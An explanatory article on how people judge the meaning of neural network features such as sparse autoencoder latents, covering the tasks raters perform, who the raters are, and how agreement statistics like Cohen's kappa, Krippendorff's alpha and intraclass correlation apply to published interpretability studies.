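# Rater expertise, agreement and pattern-seeking bias in human judgments of neural network features

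## What does a person do when judging a feature?

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to find out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. One of its methods is to have people judge features. A researcher picks part of a network, collects the inputs that activate it most strongly, and shows them to a person, who says what they have in common. If the inputs are all photographs of dogs' noses, the person calls the part a dog-nose detector. Many reports about the insides of image classifiers and language models start from such judgments, so it matters how far the judgments can be trusted.

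Researchers were judging features before today's language models existed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work from the mid-2010s in which researchers examined networks one neuron at a time and reported units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Many people who now do such work hope to detect and control dangerous behaviour in a model from its internals, but the survey leaves open whether current methods can do this.

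### Features, sparse autoencoders and latents

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers called activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, in which case researchers call them polysemantic. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each thing its own direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of many neurons.

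From here on, "feature" means a direction or a single unit in a network's activations that somebody treats as representing something. Researchers often use the word more loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, elements of a learned dictionary and nodes in a circuit among the things researchers have called features, and gives the dictionary element as the dominant current sense.

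That dictionary comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations, x, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_M(x)·d_M

Here b is a constant offset, each d is a fixed direction of length one, and each f(x) is a number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of that direction in the current input. M is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues took a layer of 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions. Their training reduces both the squared distance between x and its reconstruction and a multiple of the sum of all the f values. The second quantity penalizes activity, so the autoencoder learns to rebuild each x from a few directions and leave the rest at zero, which is why it is called "sparse". Some newer designs drop the penalty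 and keep only the k largest values.

In recent studies, raters usually judge latents, which are the individual components of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. Nothing in the training refers to human concepts, and *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the directions an SAE learns are not necessarily interpretable. After training, a latent has only an index number, so somebody has to name it.

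### How the examples reach the rater

To find out what a latent responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the network and the SAE and record the latent's activation at every token (a word or a fragment of one). They keep the passages with the highest activations, called the top-activating examples. A rater sees these on a page called a dashboard, as short snippets with the active token highlighted and a little text on either side. Bricken and colleagues drew their examples from 100 million tokens and showed four tokens of context on each side. Dashboards often also list the output words that the latent makes more or less likely. The procedure for image models is much the same, with pictures in place of text snippets.

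The examples with the highest activations are a biased sample, though. Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until one looks at weaker activations. Even a latent with a clear meaning is less selective when it is weakly active. For one of their latents, which responds to Arabic script, 98 percent of the tokens with activations above 5 are Arabic, but the share falls to 25 percent where the latent is barely active. Their annotator therefore saw examples from eleven equal intervals between zero and the maximum. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, divide the activations into tenths, choose one tenth at random for each trial, and take all the active examples from it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, by contrast, asked raters for an explanation that fitted the highest activations in particular. People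 in two studies can thus answer the same question about the same latent after seeing rather different evidence.

### One latent, three judgments

Consider an invented latent and its six top-activating snippets, with the active token in bold.

| Snippet | Activation |
|---|---|
| take 20 **mg** twice a day with food | 9.4 |
| inject a further 5 **ml** of saline | 9.1 |
| has lost 3 **kg** since her last visit | 8.8 |
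| 250 **mg** of amoxicillin by mouth | 8.7 |
| drew 10 **ml** of blood from the left arm | 8.5 |
| a swelling about 2 **cm** across | 8.2 |

A rater can write a label, a short description of what the latent responds to. For this page, "measurements in medical notes" seems hard to fault. Published labels are often this short. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained SAEs on medical texts in *Explanations that Transfer*. One of their labels is the word "bone", followed by a sentence on bone tissue and regeneration and a few keywords. A language model wrote it from the same sort of examples a person would see.

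A rater can also give a rating, which is a judgment on a fixed scale. The raters in Rajamanoharan and colleagues' study typed in an explanation if they had one, then chose Yes, Maybe or No for whether the latent was interpretable. Bricken and colleagues used a 14-point rubric: up to 3 points for the rater's confidence, up to 5 for how well the strongly active tokens fit the interpretation, up to 3 for how specific the interpretation is, and up to 3 for how well the output words fit it. The invented latent would probably do well on either scale. But the rating measures how well the page fits an interpretation that the rater drew from that same page.

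In a prediction task, the rater sees two new snippets without their activations, such as "fold in 200 g of flour" and "the nurse changed the dressing", and must say which one activates the latent. Suppose the latent is active on any unit of measurement that follows a number, in cookery and road-building as well as medicine, and clinical texts top the list only because their activations are slightly higher. A rater who believes the medical label will pick the nurse, but the right answer is the flour. The experimenter can check the answer against the recorded activation without relying on her own opinion. She has no such record for checking the label or the Yes, and to test the label she would first have to turn it into predictions.

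Published prediction tasks take several forms. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), a study of an image classifier, participants saw reference images and chose which of two other images also strongly activated the unit. They gave their confidence from 1 to 3 with the same click, and then learned the right answer. Paulo and Belrose show five text snippets, four of which activate the latent, and ask the rater to find the intruder, the one that does not. They highlight random tokens in the intruder so that the highlighting does not give it away. Over 56 latents, people found the intruder 65 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing, and 78 percent of the time when the examples came from the strongest activations. Raters did not have to put the latent's meaning into words. Bouchacourt and Brison give the rater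 a ready-made label and a passage, with four possible answers from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". An error in this task may come from the rater or the label.

How much a right answer proves depends on the other snippet. If the two new snippets had been "took 50 mg at noon" and "the match ended in a draw", a rater using the medical label would have done just as well as one using the true label.

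### Who the raters are

In work on SAEs, the raters are often interpretability researchers, and frequently the study's own authors. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors in Bricken and colleagues, scored all 412 activation intervals, which covered 162 latents and neurons. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two authors rated 30 random latents from each SAE together, so they gave a joint verdict and there is no measure of how far they would have agreed if they had worked separately. Paulo and Belrose also did their intruder task themselves. Researchers know how to read a dashboard, but they may also want a particular method to succeed, so careful studies blind them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues hid which SAE, layer and site each latent came from, except for a slip with the attention layers of one model. This kind of blinding stops a rater from favouring one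 method over another, but not from being too generous to all of them.

Crowdworkers are people hired online by the task, and they need no knowledge of neural networks. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) moved the image task from the laboratory to Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, where workers earned about 15 dollars an hour. The online version included instruction and practice trials, as well as catch trials to detect inattention. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) collected three answers for each trial. The paid contractors who wrote and evaluated descriptions of neurons for *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) also roughly fit this category.

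Subject specialists know the material that the network processes, though they may not know how the network works. Bouchacourt and Brison asked five clinicians to predict whether latents would activate on 30 medical passages. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 passages, and in the other three a latent activated when the clinicians had not expected it to. The latents came from the 60 with the best interpretability scores, so the result describes highly interpretable latents rather than typical ones.

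### Agreement and truth

The reliability of a judgment is easy to confuse with its validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgments of the same item agree, while validity is how accurately a judgment describes the network, whether or not anyone else shares it.

Two raters who see the six snippets and do not confer might both write "measurements in medical notes" and both choose Yes. They would agree completely, but their label would be false, because the latent responds just as much to measurements of flour. They would agree because they worked from the same six clinical snippets, and a third and a fourth rater would very likely give the same answer. If one of them instead noticed that every highlighted token is a unit and wrote "units of measurement after a number", while the other kept the medical label, one label would be true but the raters would disagree. Someone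 who saw only the two answers could not tell which was true, or whether either was.

When raters often give the same feature incompatible labels, many of those labels must be wrong. But agreement does not guarantee that a label is right, especially since people can find a common theme even in examples chosen at random.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treats a label as a claim that the neuron activates on all and only the inputs that express some concept. The medical label fails the "only" condition because the latent is also active in recipes. "Words that follow a number" would fail the "all" condition because the latent does not activate on "3 dogs".

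Such mismatches occur in real networks. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) named their paper, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, after one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports incorrect machine-written labels among the latents it examines, and describes a latent that is most active on the English words "living room" but does not respond to the French. A rater who saw only English snippets could not tell whether the latent responded to the phrase or the idea. The two raters in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* required a clear pattern in all of the top 20 examples and in weaker ones as well. They still expected that they had confidently interpreted some latents that were polysemantic and missed the meaning of some abstract ones.

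### What rests on these judgments

Papers that introduce new SAE designs often claim that the new latents are as interpretable as those of older designs, based partly or wholly on human ratings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues collected 342 ratings from two small groups of raters. They scored No as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2, estimated their design's advantage at 0.13 (90 percent interval 0 to 0.26), and concluded that its latents were at least comparable. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) used five raters to compare three designs and found them similarly interpretable. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, then repeated those ratings as evidence about a subset of its own latents. A Yes in these studies means only that the rater found an explanation, which may be wrong.

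Automated judgments also depend on human ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) notes that an SAE often has tens of thousands of latents, too many to describe by hand, and Ronge and colleagues report that the largest in one Anthropic study had about 34 million. Language models therefore write the labels and test them by predicting activations. Along with the 2023 work, OpenAI published machine-written descriptions of all 307,200 neurons of its model GPT-2, and judged them worse than descriptions written by people. Models have improved a great deal since then, but researchers still check them against human judgments. *C²R* (2026) justifies using GPT-5-mini as a judge by a 97.3 percent match with human answers and a correlation of 0.74, though these two measures clearly differ in how much agreement they show. In *From Input to Output*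 (2026), two annotators rated the plausibility of machine-written interpretations of 40 features, and the system's pass-or-fail verdicts matched one annotator's ratings on 38 features and the other's on 37.

Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they trusted no metric more than human judgment. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and consider a model's judgments valid only to the extent that they correlate with it. If human judgment is the standard, an error that people and models share will go undetected. A language model shown the six clinical snippets might well write the same medical label as the two raters and receive a perfect score.

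The harm from such an error depends on how the feature is used. One use Bricken and colleagues foresee is monitoring, in which a developer watches a particular feature while the model runs. If a developer trusted the invented latent's medical label and used it to catch a model leaking patients' records, it would flag every cake recipe and miss any diagnosis without a measurement in it.

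## How is agreement between raters measured?

When two people have judged the same latents separately, the simplest way to compare their answers is raw agreement, the share of latents on which they gave the same answer. If they both say Yes to 15 of 20 latents, both say No to 2 and differ on 3, their raw agreement is 17 out of 20, or 85 percent. Raw agreement is easy to calculate, but it can be high even if neither rater looked at the latents. Statisticians have therefore devised other measures, some that allow for chance and some that suit scores or rankings better than a count of matches does.

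| Statistic | Raters | Answers it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Any categories |
| Cohen's kappa | The same two throughout | Categories without an order |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any number, not necessarily the same people for each item | Categories without an order |
| Weighted kappa | The same two throughout | Ordered categories, such as No, Maybe, Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number, with gaps in the data | Categories, ordered categories or scores |
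| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Numerical scores |
| Rank correlation | Two | Scores of which only the order matters |

### Agreement by chance

In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, Bland invents four observers who answer yes or no about the same 100 subjects. Observer A says yes to 20 and no to 80. Observer B has the same totals and matches A on 80 subjects. Observer C says no to everybody and also matches A on 80. Observer D's answers are unrelated to A's, but they still match on 68 because each observer says no 80% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). By raw agreement, B and C are equally good, even though C could have given the same answers without examining any of the subjects.

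Raw agreement also depends on the number of possible answers. Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two people who answer at random will match half the time with two options and a third of the time with three. A raw agreement of 60 percent is therefore a worse result on a Yes/No question than on a scale of Yes, Maybe and No.

Kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for both problems:

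kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is raw agreement as a proportion. Expected agreement is how often the raters would match if they answered independently at their usual rates. To find it, one multiplies the two raters' rates for each answer and adds the products. The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. A kappa of 1 means that the raters always match, 0 means that they match as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means that they match less often than that. For Bland's observers, kappa is about 0.37 between A and B, and exactly 0 between A and either of the others.

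Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each rater's own answer rates. An older coefficient, Scott's pi, pools both raters' answers and uses the combined rates for each of them. Artstein and Poesio show that pi is never higher than kappa and that the two are equal when both raters give each answer at the same rate. In practice the two coefficients seldom differ much. In one example from the paper, two coders sort 100 utterances into statements and requests. One finds 30 statements and the other finds 40, and pi is 0.341 while kappa is 0.348. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooled rates for measuring reliability, since the aim is usually to learn how well the procedure would work with other raters, who will have other habits. But they see a use for separate rates in cases like stock advice, where a recommendation to buy deserves more trust if it comes from an optimist and a pessimist than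 if it comes from two optimists.

### Agreement on 87 sets of sentences

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports counts that show how this correction can change a result. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and said whether each set had a pattern. Some sets were the top-activating sentences for a neuron in BERT, a language model. Others were the top-activating sentences for a random direction in activation space, and the rest were random sets, drawn without regard to any feature.

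The paper reports the number of sets on which both annotators said yes, both said no, or they disagreed. It does not report how many times each annotator said yes, which is needed to calculate Cohen's kappa. The reported counts are enough to calculate a coefficient that uses the annotators' pooled yes-rate instead. For the 25 neurons, the annotators agreed on 23 sets, so observed agreement is 0.92. Of their 50 answers, 42 were yes: two for each of the 20 sets on which both said yes, and one for each of the 2 disagreements. The pooled yes-rate is therefore 0.84, and expected agreement is 0.84² + 0.16², or 0.731. The coefficient is (0.92 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731), or 0.70.

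| Sets | Both yes | Both no | Split | Raw agreement | Yes answers | Expected agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 20 | 3 | 2 | 92% | 84% | 73% | 0.70 |
| 33 random directions | 27 | 0 | 6 | 82% | 91% | 83% | −0.10 |
| 29 random sets | 4 | 14 | 11 | 62% | 33% | 56% | 0.14 |
| All 87 | 51 | 17 | 19 | 78% | 70% | 58% | 0.48 |

The counts for the three kinds of set come from the paper, and the rest of the table is calculated from them. Not knowing which annotator said yes in each split set makes little difference to Cohen's kappa. Kappa would be highest if the same annotator had said yes in all of them, at 0.71 for the neurons, 0 for the random directions, 0.26 for the random sets and 0.51 overall.

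The annotators' raw agreement of 82 percent on the random directions is no better than chance. Sixty of their 66 answers were yes, and two people who said yes that often without reading the sentences would match on 83 percent of the sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that the annotators split on only 18 percent of the random directions, compared with 38 percent of the random sets, and take this as a sign that they agreed more about top-activating sentences. The annotators did match more often on the random directions, but their high rate of yes answers accounts for all of that agreement.

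When there are two possible answers and the rates are pooled, algebra in Artstein and Poesio's article reduces the coefficient to the difference between two percentages. The first is how often the other annotator says yes when one has said yes, and the second is how often the other says yes when one has said no. For the neurons these are 95 and 25 percent, a difference of 0.70. For the random sets they are 42 and 28 percent. For the random directions they are 90 and 100 percent, because on each of the six occasions when one annotator said no, the other said yes.

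The coefficient for all 87 sets together is 0.48. Most of the top-activating sets held an obvious pattern and most of the random sets did not, so the annotators had a clearer difference to detect than in the random directions alone. But 0.48 does not measure their agreement about individual neurons or directions. If they had answered independently within each kind of set, at the yes-rate for that kind, the coefficient for all 87 would still be 0.32, because both annotators said yes more often to top-activating sentences than to random ones. A study that mixes real features with controls should therefore report agreement within each group as well as overall.

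### Lopsided answers

People have long disputed whether kappa is a fair measure of agreement when almost all the answers are the same. In a simple model from Bland, every item has a true answer and each rater gives it with the same probability. Under this model, two raters who are each right 95 percent of the time will match on 90.5 percent of the items, regardless of how many have yes as the true answer. But their kappa is 0.81 if the true answer is yes for half the items, 0.61 if it is yes for 90 percent, and 0.14 if it is yes for 99 percent.

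Artstein and Poesio think the low values are justified. They see reliability as the ability to distinguish between categories. When one category is very common, raters who do not distinguish at all will also agree most of the time, so the test of reliability is whether raters agree on the rare category.

The two positions are compatible. A low kappa on lopsided answers means that the data contain little evidence of skill, not that the raters have none. The kappa of −0.10 for random directions does not show that Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators were careless. They may have been excellent judges who saw 33 sets that nearly all held a pattern, and those sets could not have distinguished them from two people who say yes to everything.

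One way to avoid the low values is to use a coefficient called S, which assumes that raters who answer by chance choose every option equally often. For the random directions, S is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.64. But Artstein and Poesio repeat Scott's 1955 objection that adding options no rater will use raises S. If the annotators had also had a "cannot tell" button and never pressed it, S would have been 0.73 with the same answers.

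A better remedy is to publish the share of yes answers, or the full table of counts, beside any figure for agreement. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, describes a panel that reviewed whether a group of caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of reviewers agreed on between 60 and 82.5 percent of the cases. If each reviewer had rated 80 percent of the operations as appropriate, chance alone would have produced 68 percent agreement, so readers need that share to tell whether the reviewers agreed more often than chance would predict. In *From Input to Output*, the automatic system and one annotator agreed in 38 of 40 cases when judging features. Kappa would be 0.90 if each had passed half of the features, and 0.72 if each had passed 90 percent.

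### More raters and finer scales

Crowdsourced studies often have three or more answers for each item, and not always from the same people. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, handles this by counting the pairs of workers who agree. If two workers say yes to a latent and one says no, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that latent is one third. The observed agreement is the average over all latents. Expected agreement is calculated from the pooled rates, so despite its name, the statistic is closer to Scott's pi than to Cohen's kappa.

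Bland reports that ten therapists classified 40 statements from family discussions as spoken in the role of adult, parent or child. All ten agreed on some statements. On one statement they split four, four and two, so only 13 of the 45 pairs of therapists agreed. Fleiss' kappa over the 40 statements was 0.43.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead. In the general form that Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives,

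alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For yes-or-no answers, expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn without replacement from the pooled answers will differ. The 33 random directions received 60 yes answers and 6 no answers, so that chance is 0.168. The annotators disagreed on 6 of the 33, or 0.182, so alpha is −0.08, close to the −0.10 above. The small gap comes from drawing without replacement, and it shrinks as the number of answers grows. Alpha also works when some raters have skipped some items, which is common when there are more latents than one person is willing to rate, and it lets researchers count some disagreements as worse than others.

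Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally, even on an ordered scale. If one rater calls a latent interpretable, a Maybe from the other rater counts the same as a No, although Maybe is closer. *Weighted kappa* (Cohen, 1968) introduced a version that gives partial credit. The researcher assigns a distance to each pair of answers, with 0 for identical answers. Weighted kappa is 1 minus the average distance between the two raters' answers divided by the average distance expected by chance.

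The researcher chooses the distances between categories, and this choice can change weighted kappa a good deal. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) gives the diagnoses that two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, made from the records of 149 patients. The scale had four steps, from certain multiple sclerosis down to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same step for 64 patients, were one step apart for another 64, and were further apart for the other 21. Calculated from these diagnoses, ordinary kappa is 0.21. Weighted kappa is 0.38 if distance is measured in steps and 0.52 if the number of steps is squared, which makes large disagreements count much more. A study that reports weighted kappa therefore has to give its weights.

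These coefficients mean little unless the raters worked separately. As Artstein and Poesio summarize him, Krippendorff asks for at least three raters, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. Long-standing colleagues, whom many studies of features use as raters, would not satisfy him, because they may agree based on shared knowledge of the project that is not in the instructions.

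### Scores, rankings and strict raters

The two neurologists disagreed partly because one made the diagnosis more readily. The Winnipeg neurologist put 84 of the 149 patients in the "certain" class, and the New Orleans neurologist put only 44 there. People who rate features on a numerical scale may differ in the same way, and some of the most popular statistics do not measure this difference.

Researchers usually measure agreement between scores with a correlation. The Pearson correlation is 1 whenever one rater's scores are an increasing linear function of the other's, even if one rater always scores lower. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Spearman's version replaces each rater's scores with ranks and correlates the ranks. Kendall's version is the share of item pairs that both raters put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Rank correlation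 suits some questions, such as whether an automatic score puts latents in the same order as a person would. On a short scale such as No, Maybe and Yes, many items tie, and versions of rank correlation differ in how they handle ties.

The intraclass correlation is more flexible. Tinsley and Weiss (1975), in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments*, describe it as the proportion of the variance in the ratings that comes from differences between the things rated. In their invented example, three judges score ten counsellors for empathy from 1 to 9. The first judge gives two counsellors each of the scores from 1 to 5, the second scores every counsellor 2 points higher than the first, and the third scores every counsellor 4 points higher than the first. No two judges give a counsellor the same score, but they put the counsellors in the same order with the same gaps. The intraclass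 correlation is 1.00 if the researcher ignores the difference in level and 0.18 if she counts it as error.

The lower figure comes from the formula

R = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

Here k is the number of judges, W is the variance among the scores each counsellor received, averaged across counsellors, and B is k times the variance of the counsellors' average scores. In the example k is 3, W is 4 and B is 6.67, so R is 2.67 / 14.67, or 0.18. Removing the constant differences between the judges reduces W to 0 and raises R to 1.

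Suppose these were scores for ten latents, and a study counted every latent with a score of 5 or more as interpretable. By the strictest judge's scores, 2 of the 10 would be interpretable, compared with 6 by the middle judge's and all 10 by the most generous judge's. Every correlation between the judges would still be perfect. So when a paper cites a high correlation as evidence of reliability and then reports what percentage of latents are interpretable, the correlation does not support that percentage.

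Tinsley and Weiss recommend choosing which form to report based on how the ratings will be used. If every rater scores every item and only averages or rankings matter, differences in level between raters need not count as error. A comparison of two SAE designs can fit this case if each rater scores latents from both. If different raters score different items, or the researcher wants the result to hold for other raters, the differences should count as error. The form also depends on other choices, such as whether the figure describes a single rater or the average of several. *Intraclass correlations* (1979) distinguishes six forms and gives guidelines for choosing among them, so "ICC = 0.8" is hard to interpret unless the form is specified.

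A low intraclass correlation can also be misleading. Tinsley and Weiss describe three judges who give every counsellor a score of 3, 4 or 5. The judges are rarely far apart, but their intraclass correlation is low because the scores hardly vary from one counsellor to the next. The same will happen in a study that asks people to rate only latents already known to be clear, just as kappa can be low when most answers fall in one category.

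### Verbal labels and small samples

Papers often describe a kappa value in words, usually those of Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, the neurologists. On this scale, the neurologists' agreement is fair or moderate, depending on the weights.

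Other fields use other standards. Bland prefers a version by the statistician Douglas Altman, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "good". In content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, a common rule attributed to Krippendorff treats values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. He later wrote that even 0.8 was a fairly low standard. The 0.70 for BERT's neurons is therefore substantial or good on some scales, but enough only for tentative conclusions under the content analysis rule. The 0.48 for all 87 sets is moderate on some scales and too low to use under that rule. Artstein and Poesio, reviewing ten years of practice in their field, call deciding how much agreement is enough "little more than a black art".

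The words also don't show how the mix of items affects agreement. Bland's two raters, who are right 95 percent of the time, would have "almost perfect" agreement on a balanced set but "slight" agreement on a set where 99 percent of the true answers are yes.

A label suggests more precision than a small study can give. Bland's approximate standard error for kappa is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − e)²) )

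where p is observed agreement, e is expected agreement and n is the number of items. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of kappa. Consider two raters who each say yes half the time and match on 80 percent of the items, which makes their kappa 0.60. With 25 items the interval runs from 0.29 to 0.91, and with 40 items from 0.35 to 0.85. Either study would be compatible with agreement that Landis and Koch call fair and with agreement that they call almost perfect.

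Lopsided answers widen the interval further because they bring e close to 1. As a rough guide, the formula gives the pooled coefficients intervals of −0.26 to 0.54 for the 29 random sets and −0.90 to 0.70 for the 33 random directions. These overlap so much that the ranking of the two groups could easily be due to chance. The interval for all 87 sets is 0.28 to 0.69. For the 25 neurons it is 0.31 to 1.10, which shows that the approximation has failed, since kappa cannot exceed 1. Bland advises using it only when there are more than about five matches and five mismatches, and the annotators had two mismatches on the neurons.

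For alpha, Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many new samples from the real items, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the coefficient for each. This does not help with the random directions, because none of the 33 sets received two "no" answers. No new sample could contain such a set either, so the coefficient could never rise above zero. The interval would be narrow and entirely negative, which would look like proof that the annotators could not agree.

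Cicchetti and Fleiss ran simulations in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic* and found that, for ratings on an ordered scale, the significance test for weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases to be valid, depending on the length of the scale.

Passing a significance test is a weak result. The ten therapists' kappa of 0.43 was almost 20 standard errors above zero, so their classifications were not random, but this doesn't show that they were good enough for any purpose. Cohen himself considered it trivial to show that kappa was better than chance, because one expects much more of a measurement. For the two raters with a kappa of 0.60, it would take about 250 items to show that this estimate was within 0.1 of the true value, far more than were used in the human tests in Paulo and Belrose's study and in *From Input to Output*.

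## How much do raters agree about features?

Published figures for rater agreement about the insides of neural networks range from a kappa of 0.40 or less to 0.96. The raters did very different tasks. Some picked the odd one out of five snippets, while others described a set of pictures in their own words, so it helps to consider the figures separately for each task.

### Predictions

When a question has a right answer, accuracy limits how much raters can disagree. Two people who are each right on a share p of the trials must give the same answer on at least 2p − 1 of them, because each is wrong on only 1 − p of them. In Paulo and Belrose's intruder task, people found the snippet that did not activate the latent only 65 percent of the time. At that accuracy, two people might agree on as few as 30 percent of the trials.

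In a separate check of agreement, Paulo and Belrose had two people each do 3 to 5 trials on each of 40 latents. Each person's score on a latent was the share of trials they answered correctly. The two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87, and with 40 latents the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.77 to 0.93.

The correlation shows that the two people found the same latents easy, but not that they gave the same answers. Suppose both do the same four trials on a latent, and one gets only the first wrong while the other gets only the last wrong. Both score 75 percent, which contributes to the correlation, even though they answered differently on half the trials.

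Four trials is also very few. Someone with a 65 percent chance on each trial will get all four right 18 percent of the time, and one or none right 13 percent of the time. If the two people's luck were independent, a correlation of 0.87 would be likely only if almost every latent were either very easy or nearly impossible. But in the larger set of 56 latents, about half scored between 30 and 80 percent, with a third above that range and one in seven below it. So the 0.87 may be partly due to chance, or to both people having seen the same trials, since a hard trial lowers both scores. The two people also look less alike when compared with a third rater, the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5, whose scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

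*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* compares crowdworkers answer by answer. Most workers first saw nine reference images for a unit in an image classifier. They then saw two copies of another image, each with a square patch over a different part, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more strongly. Random guessing would be right half the time.

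The study had five conditions with 50 workers in each. One group saw photographs as references, one saw synthetic images optimized to activate the unit, one saw a mixture of the two, one saw photographs with everything blurred except one important patch, and one saw no references. Each condition used ten sets of 18 scored trials. Five workers did each set, which gives ten pairs of workers to compare per set.

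The average kappas were at most 0.40, which the paper calls "systematic but fairly low" agreement. If workers choose left and right equally often, a kappa of 0.40 means that two workers match on 70 percent of the trials. Workers who saw references were right about 67 percent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, two such workers would both be right on 45 percent of the trials and both be wrong on 11 percent, so they would match on only 56 percent. To match on 70 percent, they must both be wrong on 18 percent, so at the top of the kappa range some of the agreement came from shared mistakes.

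Some of this agreement probably came from habits unrelated to the unit. Workers who saw no references still chose correctly 60 percent of the time. The researchers also tried fixed rules that ignore the references, such as choosing the copy whose patch hides the less eye-catching part of the image, according to a model of where people look. On average, the workers' answers agreed more closely with this rule than with one another's.

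The type of reference image affected agreement but not accuracy. Workers who saw photographs made more similar decisions than those who saw synthetic images. The authors suggest this is because people are more familiar with photographs and so use the same information in them. Workers were right 66 to 68 percent of the time with either type. Two of the authors, who did all the trials, were only slightly more accurate.

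Agreement was much higher in *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compared people's predictions with a model's. Three annotators each studied activating snippets for 30 latents, wrote an explanation for each latent, and then predicted which of 15 new snippets would activate it. Their answers differed from GPT-5-mini's on 10, 15 and 11 of the 450 predictions. If all three annotators judged the same snippets, any two of them differed on at most 26, so every pair agreed at least 94 percent of the time.

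The task seems to have been easy. In one of the paper's examples, the latent responds to words for round shapes, and the rater has to separate snippets about circular craters and flying discs from snippets about traders and football coaches. With the patches, by contrast, both copies show the same photograph.

Even so, the annotators' scores for the latents correlated with the model's at only 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86. The annotator with 11 differences had a higher correlation than the one with 10. The model's average score was about 0.92, so most latents probably scored close to the maximum, and a few different answers could change how the latents ranked.

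### Ratings

A rating has no recorded right answer, so agreement between raters is often the only check on it. The 0.70 for BERT's neurons comes from only 25 sets of sentences. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) covers more material from the same model. Its annotators judged whether each of 279 clusters of words that BERT represents in similar ways was meaningful. For 187 of the clusters, they also judged whether the cluster would be meaningful when combined with its siblings, the clusters closest to it. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), which studies models that process computer programs, annotators judged whether the salient token, the one that mattered most to a model's prediction, was enough to explain that prediction. "Latent concept" in these two titles means a cluster, not a component of an SAE.

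| Question | Share of yes | Fleiss' kappa | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this cluster of words meaningful? | 87% | 0.61 | 91% |
| Is it meaningful together with its siblings? | 76% | 0.64 | 87% |
| Does the salient token explain the prediction? | 24% | 0.58 | 84% |

The first two columns of figures come from the papers. The last column is derived from them, assuming that individual annotators said yes about as often as the published shares suggest. The question with the highest raw agreement does not have the highest kappa because its answers are the most unevenly split between yes and no.

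The three kappas are similar even though the questions and models differ. They are moderate or substantial on Landis and Koch's scale, but all are below the 0.67 that content analysts require for tentative conclusions. In the study of code models, annotators accepted 95.8 percent of the machine-written labels, a share so high that raw agreement on that question would be very weak evidence of reliability.

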